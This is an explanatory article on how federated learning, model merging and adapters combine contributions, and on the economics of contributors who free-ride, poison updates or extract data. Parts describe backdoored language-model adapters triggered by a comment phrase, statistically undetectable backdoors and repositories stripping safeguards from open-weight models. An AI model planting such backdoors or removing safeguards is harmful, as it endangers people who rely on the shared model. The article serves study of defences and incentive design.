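# Shared AI models whose contributors may also exploit them

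## How shared models are built, and how a contributor can exploit one

A shared model is a machine-learning model that several parties build together. Hospitals that are not allowed to pool their patient records can still train a diagnostic model together. Phone owners can improve a keyboard's word predictions without uploading their messages, and programmers who have never met download one another's language models and combine them into new ones. These people all want a good model, but their interests often differ in other ways. Some compete with each other, some would rather leave the work to others, and a few take part to do damage. An adversarial consumer is someone who uses a shared model against the interests of its other contributors or users.

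How much a contributor can exploit a shared model depends on the method used to combine contributions. The usual methods are federated learning, model merging and adapters. All of them work on a model's weights (or parameters), the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input.

### Three ways of building a shared model

In federated learning, participants keep their data and send a central server only the changes that training makes to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method at Google. Their loop, federated averaging, is still the standard one:

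1. The server picks a random fraction of the participants and sends them the current model.
2. Each of them trains that model for a few passes over its own data.
3. Each sends back an update, the difference between the weights it received and the weights it ended with.
4. The server averages the updates, counting each in proportion to the participant's share of the data, adds the average to the model, and begins the next round.

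Suppose one of the model's weights is 1.0. Hospital A trains on 300 records and raises the weight by 0.2, while hospital B trains on 100 records and lowers it by 0.2. The server averages these changes in proportion to the number of records, so the weight changes by 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.10, and the next round starts from 1.1. The server never sees the records and so cannot count them, which means a participant can gain influence over the model by overstating how many it has.

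Averaging depends on all contributors starting from the same model weights. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average of two networks performed better than either one when both started from the same weights, but performed badly when they started from different random weights. Most platforms still use something close to this method. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 platforms and found that all offer plain federated averaging and 11 list no defence against malicious updates.

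Model merging needs no server and no rounds. Someone takes several models that other people have already fine-tuned, meaning trained further for a particular task, and combines their weights by arithmetic. The basic unit is the task vector, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined as the weights of the fine-tuned model minus the weights of the base model it started from. A merge adds task vectors back onto the base:

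merged model = base model + λ₁ × (task vector 1) + λ₂ × (task vector 2) + …

The person doing the merge chooses each scaling number λ, normally by trying several values on test data. Ilharco and colleagues mostly used one λ for the whole sum. The form above, with a separate λ for each vector, appears in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025).

Suppose a model had only two weights, (1.0, 2.0). One contributor fine-tunes it to (1.4, 2.0), which gives the task vector (0.4, 0). Another fine-tunes it to (0.9, 2.6), which gives (−0.1, 0.6). If each task vector is scaled by λ = 0.5, the merged model is (1.0 + 0.20 − 0.05, 2.0 + 0 + 0.30), or (1.15, 2.30).

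Somewhat surprisingly, this works on real networks. When Ilharco and colleagues added pairs of task vectors from eight image-classification tasks, the merged models kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average. Adding all eight together kept 91.2%. They also found 427 compatible models that other people had fine-tuned and published on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Adding the most helpful task vectors from these to their own models raised the average score on four language tasks from 78.1 to 78.6. The gain is small, but it required no training and no access to anyone's data.

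As in federated learning, the models being combined must share a starting point. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains why with a bound on the loss, the error that training minimises. The loss of an average of two models can exceed the mean of their two losses by at most L/8 times the squared distance between their weights, where L limits how sharply the loss can curve. Models fine-tuned from one base tend to stay close together, so the possible excess is small. Anyone can download the parameters of popular open-weight models, so any contributor, honest or not, can start from the same base.

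An adapter stores the change separately from the model. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the most common type, in which training freezes the base model's weights and adjusts only small added matrices. For each large weight matrix W it modifies, the adapter holds two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA. The product BA is a task vector for W, stored in compressed form. By the parameter count in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter for it of rank 8 (the width of the thin matrices) has 65,536, which is 256 times fewer.

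Adapters are small files, so they are easy to share. A contributor uploads one to a model hub such as Hugging Face, and anyone with the same base model can attach it, often knowing only the uploader's username. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, call this kind of sharing commonplace and treat it as a separate attack route, because the attacker only has to publish the file and needs no part in anyone else's training.

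People accept such risks because pooling models can improve performance. In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) approached 236 researchers, received 61 models, and combined up to 32 of them by merging and other methods. Their best systems scored 17% higher on average than Llama 3.1 405B, a single model with more than twice as many parameters as all 32 together.

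### What the three have in common

Contributors can both change a shared model and obtain the result. A federated participant changes the shared weights in one round and receives the updated weights in the next. Someone who uploads a task vector or an adapter can later download any published merge that includes it. Contributors are therefore in a stronger position than ordinary customers, who can query a finished model but don't help make it.

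The finished model also costs nothing to copy. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) bases its whole theory on this property. When a group divides money, paying one member leaves less for the others, but a group can give every member the full model. A member can pass the model on just as easily, and the group has no technical means of getting a copy back.

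Finally, the effect of a contribution is hard to see in its weights, because an update to a large language model is a list of billions of small numbers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows how to plant hidden behaviour in a large class of feedforward networks, and proves that even someone who has every weight cannot detect it. Earlier backdoors were provably undetectable only to someone with limited computing power. Here the honest and tampered networks are statistically almost the same, so more computing power does not help.

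An alternative is to test what the model does, which catches some malicious contributions. *Among Us* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) added one malicious model to a pool of five honest ones. Average performance did not fall under greedy soup, a merging method that admits a model only if it raises the merged model's score on a test set. The filter works here because the malicious models gave bad answers to ordinary questions. It offers much less protection against a model that scores well on the test and misbehaves elsewhere.

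### Five forms of exploitation

Free-riding is taking the shared model while contributing little or nothing. The simplest version, according to *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025), is to send the server back the same model it sent out. A more careful free-rider first adds a little noise to the model, because an update of exactly zero would look suspicious.

A participant misleads rivals when it sends false contributions to make them rely on a worse model. Suppose three lenders train a joint model to predict defaults, and one of them reverses the sign of its update and enlarges it. *MURIM* (2025) describes this attack as model poisoning. Poisoning in general means contributing data or updates designed to change a model in the contributor's interest. The other two lenders then misjudge borrowers, but the cheating lender knows what it sent and may be able to correct for it in its own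 copy.

Extracting others' data means working backwards from the shared model, or from the updates, to what the other participants trained on. Hospital A in the earlier example knows that the weight moved by 0.10 and that its own update contributed 0.15. If it also knows how the server weighted the two hospitals, it can calculate that B sent an update of −0.05 ÷ 0.25 = −0.2. An update can reveal training data. In a simple text model that takes word counts as input, for example, the non-zero entries of an update can show which words a user typed, as McMahan and colleagues noted. With many participants, the subtraction yields only a blend of the others' updates, but a contributor may still be able to learn cruder facts, such as whether a particular record was in the training set (membership inference) or whether a participant's data has some group-level attribute (property inference).

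A contributor can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen. An adapter for programming might write sound code until a certain phrase appears in a comment, and then insert a security hole. Li and colleagues distinguish backdoors from a general weakening of a model's safety training, which shows across many inputs and needs no trigger. Chen and colleagues found that laboratory tests often overstate the threat to federated learning, partly because they let the attacker take part in far more rounds than random selection would allow. Merging has no random selection to limit an attacker, because whoever chooses the models to merge adds the whole task vector at once.

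Repurposing covers removing a finished model's safeguards and repackaging others' work. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 repositories on Hugging Face connected with removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held original uncensored models, 8,164 held copies compressed for easier use, 547 held merges, and 178 held datasets. A language model sorted the repositories, and the count is of repositories rather than distinct models, but the proportions suggest that most of the activity is redistribution.

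Repackaging is harder to measure because a missing credit may be mere carelessness, but missing credits are common. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 2,104 cases in which an application used a model with a proper copyright notice, and found that the application kept the notice in 121. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that restrictions on use are usually lost too. Licences written to forbid uses such as surveillance survived 4.2% of the steps from model to application.

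### The incentives behind free-riding

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and if it is non-excludable, meaning that nobody can stop people who don't pay or contribute from using it. Street lighting is the usual example. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) describes the federated model as a "non-excludable public good" because all participants benefit from its accuracy, regardless of how much effort they put in.

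That is true of the standard loop, in which the server sends everyone the same model, but the server doesn't have to work this way. It could withhold the model from some participants or, as Sim and colleagues propose, give each party a different one according to the value of its data. An open hub loses this control over a model once someone has downloaded it.

Whether people contribute to such a good depends on what they expect from each other. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only its own. Procaccia and colleagues illustrate it with two players, Alice and Bob, who each need a model that handles two kinds of case. Suppose 98% of Alice's data are of the first kind and 98% of Bob's are of the second. If each contributes one labelled example, those two examples will very probably cover both kinds. If Bob contributes nothing, Alice must keep labelling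 until a case of the second kind comes up, which takes 50 draws on average. She won't stop sooner, because having a working model matters more to her than avoiding the labelling, and Bob has no reason to start contributing. This arrangement is therefore also an equilibrium, even though it requires far more labelling.

Alice's position also shows that individual rationality is a weak condition. It requires only that joining leave a participant no worse off than working alone. Sim and colleagues define it by the model a party receives, which must be at least as valuable as the one it could train on its own data. The condition holds for Alice even though Bob is free-riding, because she does all the work, as she would have done alone, and ends with a model that meets her needs.

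The condition is harder to meet among competitors, because how much a party benefits also depends on how much its rivals' models improve. Sim and colleagues mention that parties fear losing their competitive edge when they share data. A lender may be worse off for having joined if its predictions improve slightly while its rivals' improve a great deal.

### Why ordinary security fits badly

Conventional security distinguishes insiders from outsiders. *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (Abad, Picek and colleagues, 2022) applies this distinction to federated learning. Outsiders can at most intercept messages or query the model, while insiders, meaning the server and the participants, have access to the weights and the training process. Encryption and passwords are useful for keeping outsiders out, but they don't stop a participant from logging in with its own credentials and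 sending a correctly formatted update without doing any training. If that participant keeps the model, it hasn't stolen anything in the usual sense, because the protocol gave it the model.

With merges and adapters, it is hard to tell contributors from outsiders. The person who fine-tuned a model may not know that someone has merged it, and the person merging it may not know who made it, yet the fine-tuned weights end up in the merger's product.

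The usual assumptions about insiders leave a gap as well. Abad and colleagues report that security researchers mostly treat insiders as "honest-but-curious", meaning that they follow the rules but study any data they handle. That assumption covers data extraction but little else on the list. Sim and colleagues, who study incentives, assume honest parties and a trusted centre. Chen and colleagues, who study poisoning, assume that an attacker has broken into devices, and they treat the cost of doing so as a limit on the attack. But a lender that joins a consortium under its own name, trains on real data and then skews its updates to disadvantage its competitors doesn't need to break into anything. It gets access by signing the membership agreement, and what it does next depends on what it stands to gain.

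## Working out what each participant stands to gain

A defence that stops one kind of participant can be useless against another, so whoever designs a shared model should write down each participant's payoff before choosing any defence. Wang, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Incentivized Collaborative Learning*, give a simple template. A participant's profit is the value of the group's model to it, minus the value of the model it could have trained alone, minus the price of joining, which is negative if the group pays the participant. This covers people who want the model for its own sake. An adversarial consumer may also gain from what it does to the others, so the sum needs one more term:

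payoff = value of the shared model − value of its own model − cost of taking part + gain from exploiting others

### Who needs the model to be good

Free-riding can arise from ordinary costs, without any wish to exploit anyone. *Collaboration in Participant-Centric Federated Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposes a model in which each participant bears a cost for every record it trains on but benefits from the total that everyone trains on. The benefit is θ ln(1 + √B), where B is the total number of records in a round and θ is how much the participant cares about the model. If θ is 220 times the cost of one record, the participant wants a total of 100 records. If θ is 180 times the cost, it wants 81. When these two participants train together, the first trains on 100 records and the second on none, although the second cares about the model nearly as much.

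Huang and colleagues would deny the model to anyone who promises less than a set minimum. In most of their simulations, more than 90% of participants then contributed. The threat works because free-riders want the model, and Huang and colleagues assume that nobody wants to sabotage it. Other participants want other things:

| Participant | What it wants | What it costs to try | Does it need a good model? |
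|---|---|---|---|
| Free-rider | The model without the work | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Rival who misleads | A model that serves others worse than itself | Some training, and a worse model unless it can undo the damage | Yes, in its own copy |
| Data extractor | Other participants' records | Some computing, often on top of honest training | Not for its own use |
| Backdoor planter | Other people relying on the model | Training a contribution that passes ordinary tests | Only good enough that others use it |
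| Repurposer | A capable model to strip of safeguards or pass off as its own | A short fine-tuning run or a change of name | Yes |

The last column shows what incentives can do. A free-rider loses something if the group withholds the model, and so does a lender that misleads its rivals, as long as it still relies on its own copy. The clients in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) have a milder motive. They distort their updates only to make the shared model fit their own data better, and they also need the model to work. A repurposer wants a capable model but acts after downloading it, so any conditions have to come before the download.

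Data extractors and backdoor planters are harder to deal with because they can look like ideal contributors. A participant who wants other hospitals' records loses nothing by training honestly, and one who hides a backdoor in a programming adapter wants the adapter to be good, since nobody would install it otherwise. Paying for accuracy rewards them both, so the designer has to make the exploit harder by limiting what updates reveal or how much one contribution can change the model.

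A saboteur only wants the model to fail. It might be a company that sells a competing product and never uses the shared model, so withholding the model would not hurt it. *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (Commey, Sarpong and colleagues, 2025) leaves this motive out of the payoff. In its mechanism, the server tests each update on 200 private examples, pays 10 for an update that passes and discards the rest. Taking part costs 2. An honest participant therefore earns about 8, while a poisoner whose update fails loses 2, and the paper concludes that poisoning is irrational. But suppose damaging the model is worth V to the attacker and a poisoned update passes 5% of the time. Attacking then earns 0.05 × (10 + V) − 2, which is more than honest work earns once V exceeds 190. V could easily be that large if the payment for a round is small compared with what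 a rival could lose.

The experiment in the same paper doesn't test deterrence either, because the simulation fixed the attackers' behaviour in advance. Half of the participants trained on deliberately mislabelled data throughout, even though it lost them money. The model still recognised handwritten digits with 96.7% accuracy, compared with 43.5% under plain averaging, because the server's test kept the bad updates out.

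### Should rivals build a model together?

A firm deciding whether to share a model with a competitor has to consider how much the competitor's model would improve, even if everyone is honest. Suppose firm A's model has an accuracy of 0.85 and firm B's has 0.70, and a shared model would give both 0.90. Each firm's profit is its own accuracy plus k times its lead over the other, so k measures how much being ahead matters. Alone, A earns 0.85 + 0.15k. With the shared model it earns 0.90 and has no lead. A therefore gains 0.05 and loses 0.15k, and should join only if k is below one third. B gains 0.20 and is no longer behind, so it benefits from joining whatever k is.

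Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, derive something very like k from a standard economic model. Two firms use machine learning to cut their costs, and a firm with n records has a cost per unit of a + b/n^β. A lower β means a harder task, on which extra data stays useful for longer. The similarity of the two products is γ, which approaches 1 as they become interchangeable. The firms share all their data or none, and each knows how much the other has. All the data come from the same distribution, and training costs nothing. If the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, a firm gains from sharing when

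(2 − γ) × (fall in its own cost) > γ × (its present cost advantage over the rival)

so γ/(2 − γ) does the job of k. If each point of accuracy saves the same amount, firm A should join when γ is below 0.5. If the firms compete on price, which is fiercer, 2 − γ becomes 2 − γ − γ² and A's limit falls to about 0.45.

The firm with more data can also use the condition to work out how much its partner must bring. On an easy task (β = 1) with competition on quantity, the partner needs at least 33% of the combined data when γ is 0.5, and 39% when γ is 0.8. On a harder task (β = 0.5), 31% is enough when γ is 0.5. Sharing is therefore worthwhile more often when competition is weaker or the task is harder. Tsoy and Konstantinov found the same pattern when they simulated groups of three and four firms.

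They also model two firms bargaining over how much data to share. The smaller firm shares all its data, but the larger one may share very little. If the larger firm has ten times as much data as its rival, with γ at 0.8 and β at 1, it shares about 0.13% of its records by their approximation.

In *Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2024) model joining and contributing as separate decisions. Two firms that compete on price first decide whether to form a federation, then how much data to contribute. Once they have joined, both contribute all their data, even though this helps their rival, because product quality depends only on the pooled data and a firm that withheld some would make its own product worse too. Meng and colleagues call the firm with less data the free-rider, although it contributes all it has.

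The firm with more data may still refuse to join. It joins only if its rival's gain in quality, divided by its own, is less than (2 − γ²)/γ. For A and B the ratio is 0.20/0.05 = 4, so γ must again be below about 0.45. The limit is the same because this condition is an algebraic rearrangement of Tsoy and Konstantinov's condition for price competition. The limit also depends on the gap in data. If quality rises with the square root of the data, one of the cases that Meng and colleagues simulate, a firm with three times its rival's data joins only if γ is below 0.48, and a firm with ten times as much joins only if γ is below 0.13.

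Participants contribute fully only if contributing is free. In *Cooperate to Compete* (Nguyen, Van Huynh and Pham, 2026), firms pay to generate synthetic training data for the shared model. In the paper's experiments, stronger competition reduced both the amount of data the firms generated and their combined payoff.

B could also pay A to join. In the two-firm example this works at any k, because B's gain of 0.20 + 0.15k is larger than A's loss. Meng and colleagues find that it works only when competition is intermediate. If competition is weaker, A joins without payment. If it is stronger, two equally good and nearly identical products force prices down so far that B's gain no longer covers A's loss. The example doesn't show this because it leaves out prices and counts any lead A loses as a gain for B.

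### Sharing without giving up the lead

*Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System* (Werner, Karimireddy and Jordan, 2024) studies a market where two firms sell competing models. All customers agree on which model is better and differ only in how much they would pay for quality. If the firms share fully, their models become equally good, and the firms undercut each other's prices until both revenues fall to zero.

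If only the weaker firm, B, shares, both firms' revenues rise. With accuracy as the measure of quality, the revenue formulas give A 0.059 and B 0.012 before any sharing. If B's help raises A's accuracy to 0.90 while B's stays at 0.70, A earns 0.077 and B earns 0.015. B profits from helping a stronger rival because the wider gap in accuracy lets both firms charge more.

Werner and colleagues then propose an algorithm that can improve the weaker model too, but slowly enough that neither firm ever loses revenue by staying. Each round has three steps:

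1. The stronger firm improves its model using what it learns from both firms' data.
2. The firms calculate how good the weaker model could become before the stronger firm's revenue fell below its level in the previous round.
3. The weaker firm trains on both firms' data up to that cap, unless it has already reached its final target.

The target is the Nash bargaining solution, here the pair of model qualities that maximises the product of the two firms' revenue gains. Werner and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches it with suitably chosen step sizes, provided the weaker firm doesn't start above its target.

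That proviso excludes firm B. In this market, the weaker firm's revenue starts to fall once its quality passes four sevenths of the stronger firm's, so B, at 0.70, is already past that point and the algorithm would not change its model. If B had started at 0.30, the algorithm would have raised it to about 0.33. Neither firm has a reason to leave, but customers benefit much less than they would from full sharing. The algorithm also depends on both firms reporting their losses and gradients honestly, so a firm can still gain by sending false updates. The only experiment used handwritten digits, with 1,000 training images per firm.

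Prices matter less for search engines and hotel recommendations, where firms compete mainly on the quality of their models. For such markets, *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) proposes a contract that gives every firm the same percentage gain. A firm's profit is its market share times the chance that a visitor buys, and both depend on the precision of its model. The firm with the most data receives all the other firms' data, while each of the others receives just enough to raise its precision by the same factor.

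In the two-firm example, A goes from 0.85 to 0.90, a rise of 5.9%, and B receives enough data to go from 0.70 to about 0.74. Their relative market shares don't change, so A keeps its lead. The contract is a form of accuracy shaping, which gives each participant a model whose quality depends on how much that participant contributed. When Colin-Mourre and colleagues simulated two to ten firms with Expedia hotel bookings, profits rose by between 8% and 68%. The gains were largest when the task was hard and the firms had similar amounts of data.

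Withholding data is more tempting here than in the model of Meng and colleagues, because a firm keeps all its own records and can add them to whatever it receives. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that under-declaring doesn't benefit a firm if extra data brings diminishing returns. The precision curves they measured didn't quite meet that condition, but a single firm that under-declared gained at most 0.04%, and when two did so at once, neither gained more than 1.4%. The contract needs a trusted party to hold the raw data, and the theory assumes that firms' data differ only in quantity, so it doesn't cover a firm that submits false records.

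Drug companies provide some evidence that rivals do build models together. In *MELLODDY* (2022), each of ten pharmaceutical companies improved its own models through federated learning. The companies shared an internal representation. *Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning* (2022) explains that each built its own models on top of it for its private laboratory tests. Each company therefore kept part of its advantage outside the project.

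A newer group shares more. Apheris' *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025) lists AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda as partners in fine-tuning OpenFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. The resulting model beat every version fine-tuned on a single partner's data, according to Apheris' *FEDERATED NETWORK* page.

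The project meets most of the conditions in the market models. The task is hard, and no company brings far more data than the rest, since BioWorld's *Pharma pools structural data to boost power of AI in drug discovery* reported that each partner contributes data on several thousand protein interactions. The companies also compete by selling drugs, and a better structure prediction is only an early step towards a drug. But these companies chose to join, so we can infer little from their success about rivals that stayed away.

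### When a participant's type is unknown or changes

So far the designer has known whose payoff to work out. In an open federation, honest participants and saboteurs may look the same when they sign up, and asking them which they are may not help. *Regulating Clients' Noise Adding in Federated Learning without Verification* (2023) describes a case where two types of client both report the same type to the server. Because the server can't use these reports to tell them apart, it has to give all the clients equal weight.

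A designer who doesn't know a participant's type can write down a payoff for each possible type and weight each payoff by its probability. Suppose an honest newcomer would raise a group's accuracy by 0.01 and a saboteur would lower it by 0.20. Admitting the newcomer raises expected accuracy only if the chance that it is a saboteur is below 0.01/0.21, or about 5%. If screening limits the damage to 0.02, the threshold rises to one in three. Since the probability is usually a guess, it is more useful to work on reducing the damage than on improving the estimate.

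Some researchers build defences in this way. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (2023) gives the server a probability distribution over types of attacker and trains its defence against simulated attacks. Such a defence depends on which types are included. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (2024) concedes that the real attacker may not be among them, though it will presumably resemble one of them. Rejecting every doubtful participant would exclude honest ones and make the model worse, so *Securing NextG Systems against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning* (2023) treats exclusion as something the server can't do all the time.

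A participant's gains are even harder to work out when its motives change. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) fixes each client as honest or gaming in its main experiments and leaves clients that learn when to switch to future work. Suppose honest membership is worth 0.05 a year to a firm, and one attack is worth 0.15 but leads to expulsion. The firm gains more by staying honest if it expects more than three further years of membership. If the group announces that the project will end next year, the firm gains more by attacking. A takeover by a competitor could have the same effect immediately.

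The designer needs to recalculate the payoffs when a participant changes owner or enters a new market, or when the project gets an end date. They won't hear about every such change, and a clean record is weak reassurance because an account can behave well for months before attacking. Limits on how much one participant can change the model or learn about others' data should therefore apply to long-standing members as well as newcomers.

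## Giving better models to those who contribute more

Free-riders want the shared model, so a group can influence them by deciding how good a model they receive. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, analyze what happens when everyone gets the full model regardless of contribution, then propose a rule that ties the quality of each participant's model to the data it contributed. Their motivating example is a law that makes self-driving car companies share their driving data. Each company would have more data to train on, but less reason to collect any.

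### Why full sharing produces so little data

In their model, every participant wants the same thing, and accuracy depends only on the total number of records. A participant's utility is the accuracy of the model it receives minus the cost of the records it collected. For worked examples they use a simplified accuracy formula:

accuracy = a − 2√(k/m), or zero if that is negative

Here m is the number of records, a is the best accuracy that any amount of data could give, and k measures how hard the task is. Suppose there are ten equal participants, with a = 0.95 and k = 100. Each record costs 0.00001, so collecting 1,000 records costs as much as one percentage point of accuracy is worth.

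A participant working alone collects records until the next one would add less accuracy than it costs. Under this formula, it stops at 10,000 records. Its accuracy is 0.75 and its costs are 0.10, so its utility is 0.65.

If the ten pool their data and all receive the full model, the value of another record depends on how many the whole group has. Once the group has 10,000, nobody gains by adding more. The group therefore ends up with the same amount of data and the same accuracy as one participant working alone. One participant may collect all 10,000 records, or each may collect 1,000.

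If costs differ, the participant with the lowest cost collects all the data. It stops at the amount it would have collected alone, because beyond that another record costs more than it is worth. Everyone else pays more per record, so they have even less reason to collect more. Karimireddy and colleagues call this catastrophic free-riding. In their example, the companies together would have no more data under the law than the lowest-cost company would have collected without it.

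Sharing doesn't help either when a task is too expensive for one participant alone. Under the formula, working alone is worthwhile only if a record costs less than a³/27k, which is about 0.00032 here. (The paper prints a³/3k, which doesn't follow from its own utility formula.) At a cost of 0.001, none of the ten participants would start, either alone or under full sharing.

### Making accuracy depend on contribution

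Accuracy shaping removes the problem without payments. The server announces in advance how accurate a model each participant will get for its records:

1. Up to the amount it would have collected alone, a participant gets a model only as good as its own data could produce.
2. Beyond that amount, each extra record raises the accuracy of its model by slightly more than the record costs.
3. When this promised accuracy reaches what the pooled data can deliver, the participant gets the full model.

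In the example, the second part starts at 10,000 records and an accuracy of 0.75. With all ten participants contributing m records each, the third part starts where

0.75 + 0.00001 × (m − 10,000) = 0.95 − 2√(100/(10m))

In the solution, each member of the group has about 26,080 records. The group has about 260,800 in total, 26 times as many as under full sharing, and the accuracy is 0.91.

A participant who stopped at 15,000 records would get a model with only 0.80 accuracy, and one who contributed nothing would get nothing useful. The server can produce the weaker models by training on part of the data or by adding noise. It shouldn't have to, because until participants earn the full model, each extra record is worth slightly more to them than it costs. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no other rule collects more data without either leaving someone worse off than they would be alone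 or requiring more accuracy than the data can give.

The rule can also make an expensive task feasible. At a cost of 0.001 per record, the ten participants can collect about 713 records each and reach an accuracy of 0.71. But nobody contributing is also an equilibrium, since there is then nothing to share. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that the platform prevent this by committing to collect some data itself.

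### Where the surplus goes

In the main example, each participant's accuracy is 0.16 higher than it would be if the participant worked alone. But each participant also collects 16,080 more records, which lowers its utility by 0.16, so its utility stays at 0.65. The server has used the whole benefit of collaboration to get more data. The benefit goes to the people who use the model, such as passengers in safer cars.

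A regulator might want that result, but the participants might not, because they would be better off under full sharing, where their average utility is 0.74 despite the free-riding. The rule also leaves them almost no benefit to offset other drawbacks of joining, such as a smaller lead over rivals.

The server can leave participants some of the surplus by offering more accuracy per record. If it offers 0.00002 instead of just over 0.00001, each participant contributes about 17,620 records. Accuracy falls by less than one percentage point, to 0.90, and each participant's utility rises to 0.73. This is probably better for a group of competitors than the setting that collects the most data.

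### Other ways to divide the rewards

Sim and colleagues base the model each party receives on that party's Shapley value, which is the average amount of value the party adds when it joins, taken over every order in which the parties could join one at a time. They measure a dataset's value by how much it reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters, so the parties don't have to agree on a test set.

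In the paper's example, party 1's data are worth 7, party 2's are worth 5, and the two together are worth 8. Party 1 adds 7 if it joins first and 3 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 5. Party 2 adds 5 or 1, so its value is 3. If rewards are proportional to these values and the top party gets the full model, party 1 gets a model worth 8 and party 2 gets one worth 8 × 3/5 = 4.8, which is less than the 5 it would have had alone.

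Sim and colleagues fix this with an adjustable exponent:

reward = (party's Shapley value ÷ largest Shapley value)^ρ × value of the full model

Setting ρ to 1 gives the proportional rule, and at 0 everyone gets the full model. Party 2 does at least as well as it would alone when ρ is about 0.92 or less. At 0.5, its model is worth 6.2. To produce this weaker model, the server adds noise to the other parties' data but leaves party 2's data unchanged, so party 2 can't improve the model by retraining on its own records. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) keeps this framework but measures contributions as ratios instead of differences.

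These rewards divide the benefit of data the parties already have. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that such rewards ignore the cost of collecting more. The party with the largest Shapley value always gets the full model, so while it stays in the lead, it has no more reason to collect data than it would under full sharing.

A group can reward contributors with payments instead of better models. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) compares two schemes in which participants all use the same model and pay one another. Under one of them, Shapley payments, each participant ends up with its Shapley share of the group's total benefit, minus its own costs. This makes participants collect too much data, because the Shapley value also counts what a participant would add to smaller groups, where data are scarcer and each record is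 worth more.

The other scheme, the externality mechanism, reimburses a participant's costs and charges it for the data it benefits from. The price of a record is what one more like it would be worth to that participant. The scheme leads to the amount of data that maximises the participants' combined utility. Applied to the ten equal participants, the different rules give:

| Arrangement | Records each | Accuracy | Utility each |
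|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 10,000 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Full model for everyone | 1,000 on average | 0.75 | 0.74 on average |
| Accuracy shaping | 26,080 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy shaping, twice the reward per record | 17,620 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Shapley payments | 15,850 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Highest combined utility | 4,640 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

When participants' data differ, Shapley payments can leave a participant worse off than it would be working alone. The externality mechanism avoids this as long as nobody's data harm anyone else's model, but it divides the benefit less evenly. In one three-participant example, Alkarmi and colleagues found that one participant received 80% of its Shapley share and another 139%.

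They also trained real models on handwritten digits. At the higher of two costs, some of the three participants left under Shapley payments, even though all three had similar data and the paper's theorem implies that equal participants should stay. This is probably because real accuracy doesn't follow the formula exactly. A group should therefore measure its own accuracy curve before setting payments.

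### Cooperation over many rounds

Companies that retrain a model regularly have another reason to contribute, because what they do now can affect what others do later. *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Chen, 2021) first studies a single round. The participants who value accuracy most relative to their computing costs use all their data, at most one uses part of its data, and the rest free-ride.

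Over many rounds, the participants can agree to contribute more than they would in a single round. If anyone breaks the agreement, they all permanently return to single-round behaviour. The cheater still receives the model, but it is worse from then on.

Suppose the ten participants agree to contribute 4,640 records each, which gives each a utility of 0.81. A participant that contributes nothing gets 0.85 in that round. If the group then falls back to 1,000 records each, that participant gets 0.74 in every later round. It gains 0.04 once by cheating and loses 0.07 in each round afterwards, so the agreement holds if participants value the next round at least 37% as much as the present one.

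Zhang and colleagues simulated 200 participants who valued each round at 80% of the one before, and the number of free-riders fell from 137 to 1. With 181 participants, the amount of training data rose by 82%. The researchers assume that the server can verify contributions. If it can't, a single false accusation could end the cooperation for everyone. An announced end date would also undermine the threat of ending cooperation.

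*Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian, 2026) assumes that participants act selfishly. In each training round, a participant sends the server its model and the number of records it wants to use. It adjusts that number according to whether using one more record would leave it better off, and the server weights its model by that number. Maleki and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the numbers settle at a Nash equilibrium while the model trains. If there are several equilibria, their method can steer the group towards the one that scores best on a chosen measure of welfare.

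Everyone still gets the same model, so the method doesn't remove the incentive to free-ride. It could lead the ten equal participants to contribute 1,000 records each, but the total would still be 10,000. The method helps keep training stable while participants change how much they contribute.

### What the server has to know

To use accuracy shaping, the server needs to know each participant's costs, because they determine where the second part of the rule starts and how much it offers per record. A participant can therefore gain by exaggerating its costs. Suppose one of the ten says its records cost 0.00002 each, twice the true figure, while the others still contribute 26,080. The server then gives it the full model for about 16,900 records, and its utility rises from 0.65 to 0.74.

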